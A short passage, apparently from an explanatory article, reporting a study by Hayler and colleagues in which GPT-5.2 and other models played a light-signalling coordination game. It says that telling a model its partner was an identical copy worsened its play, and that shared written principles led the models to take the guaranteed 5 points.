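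Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it perform worse. GPT-5.2 had shown the animal about 75% of the time, but after being told this it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light for both animals. It acted as if its copy would understand the signal, although the signal carried no information.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles for working with unfamiliar partners, and the models consistently chose the guaranteed 5 points. As with Other-Play, the models started with a shared method for choosing a strategy and didn't have to agree on what the light meant.
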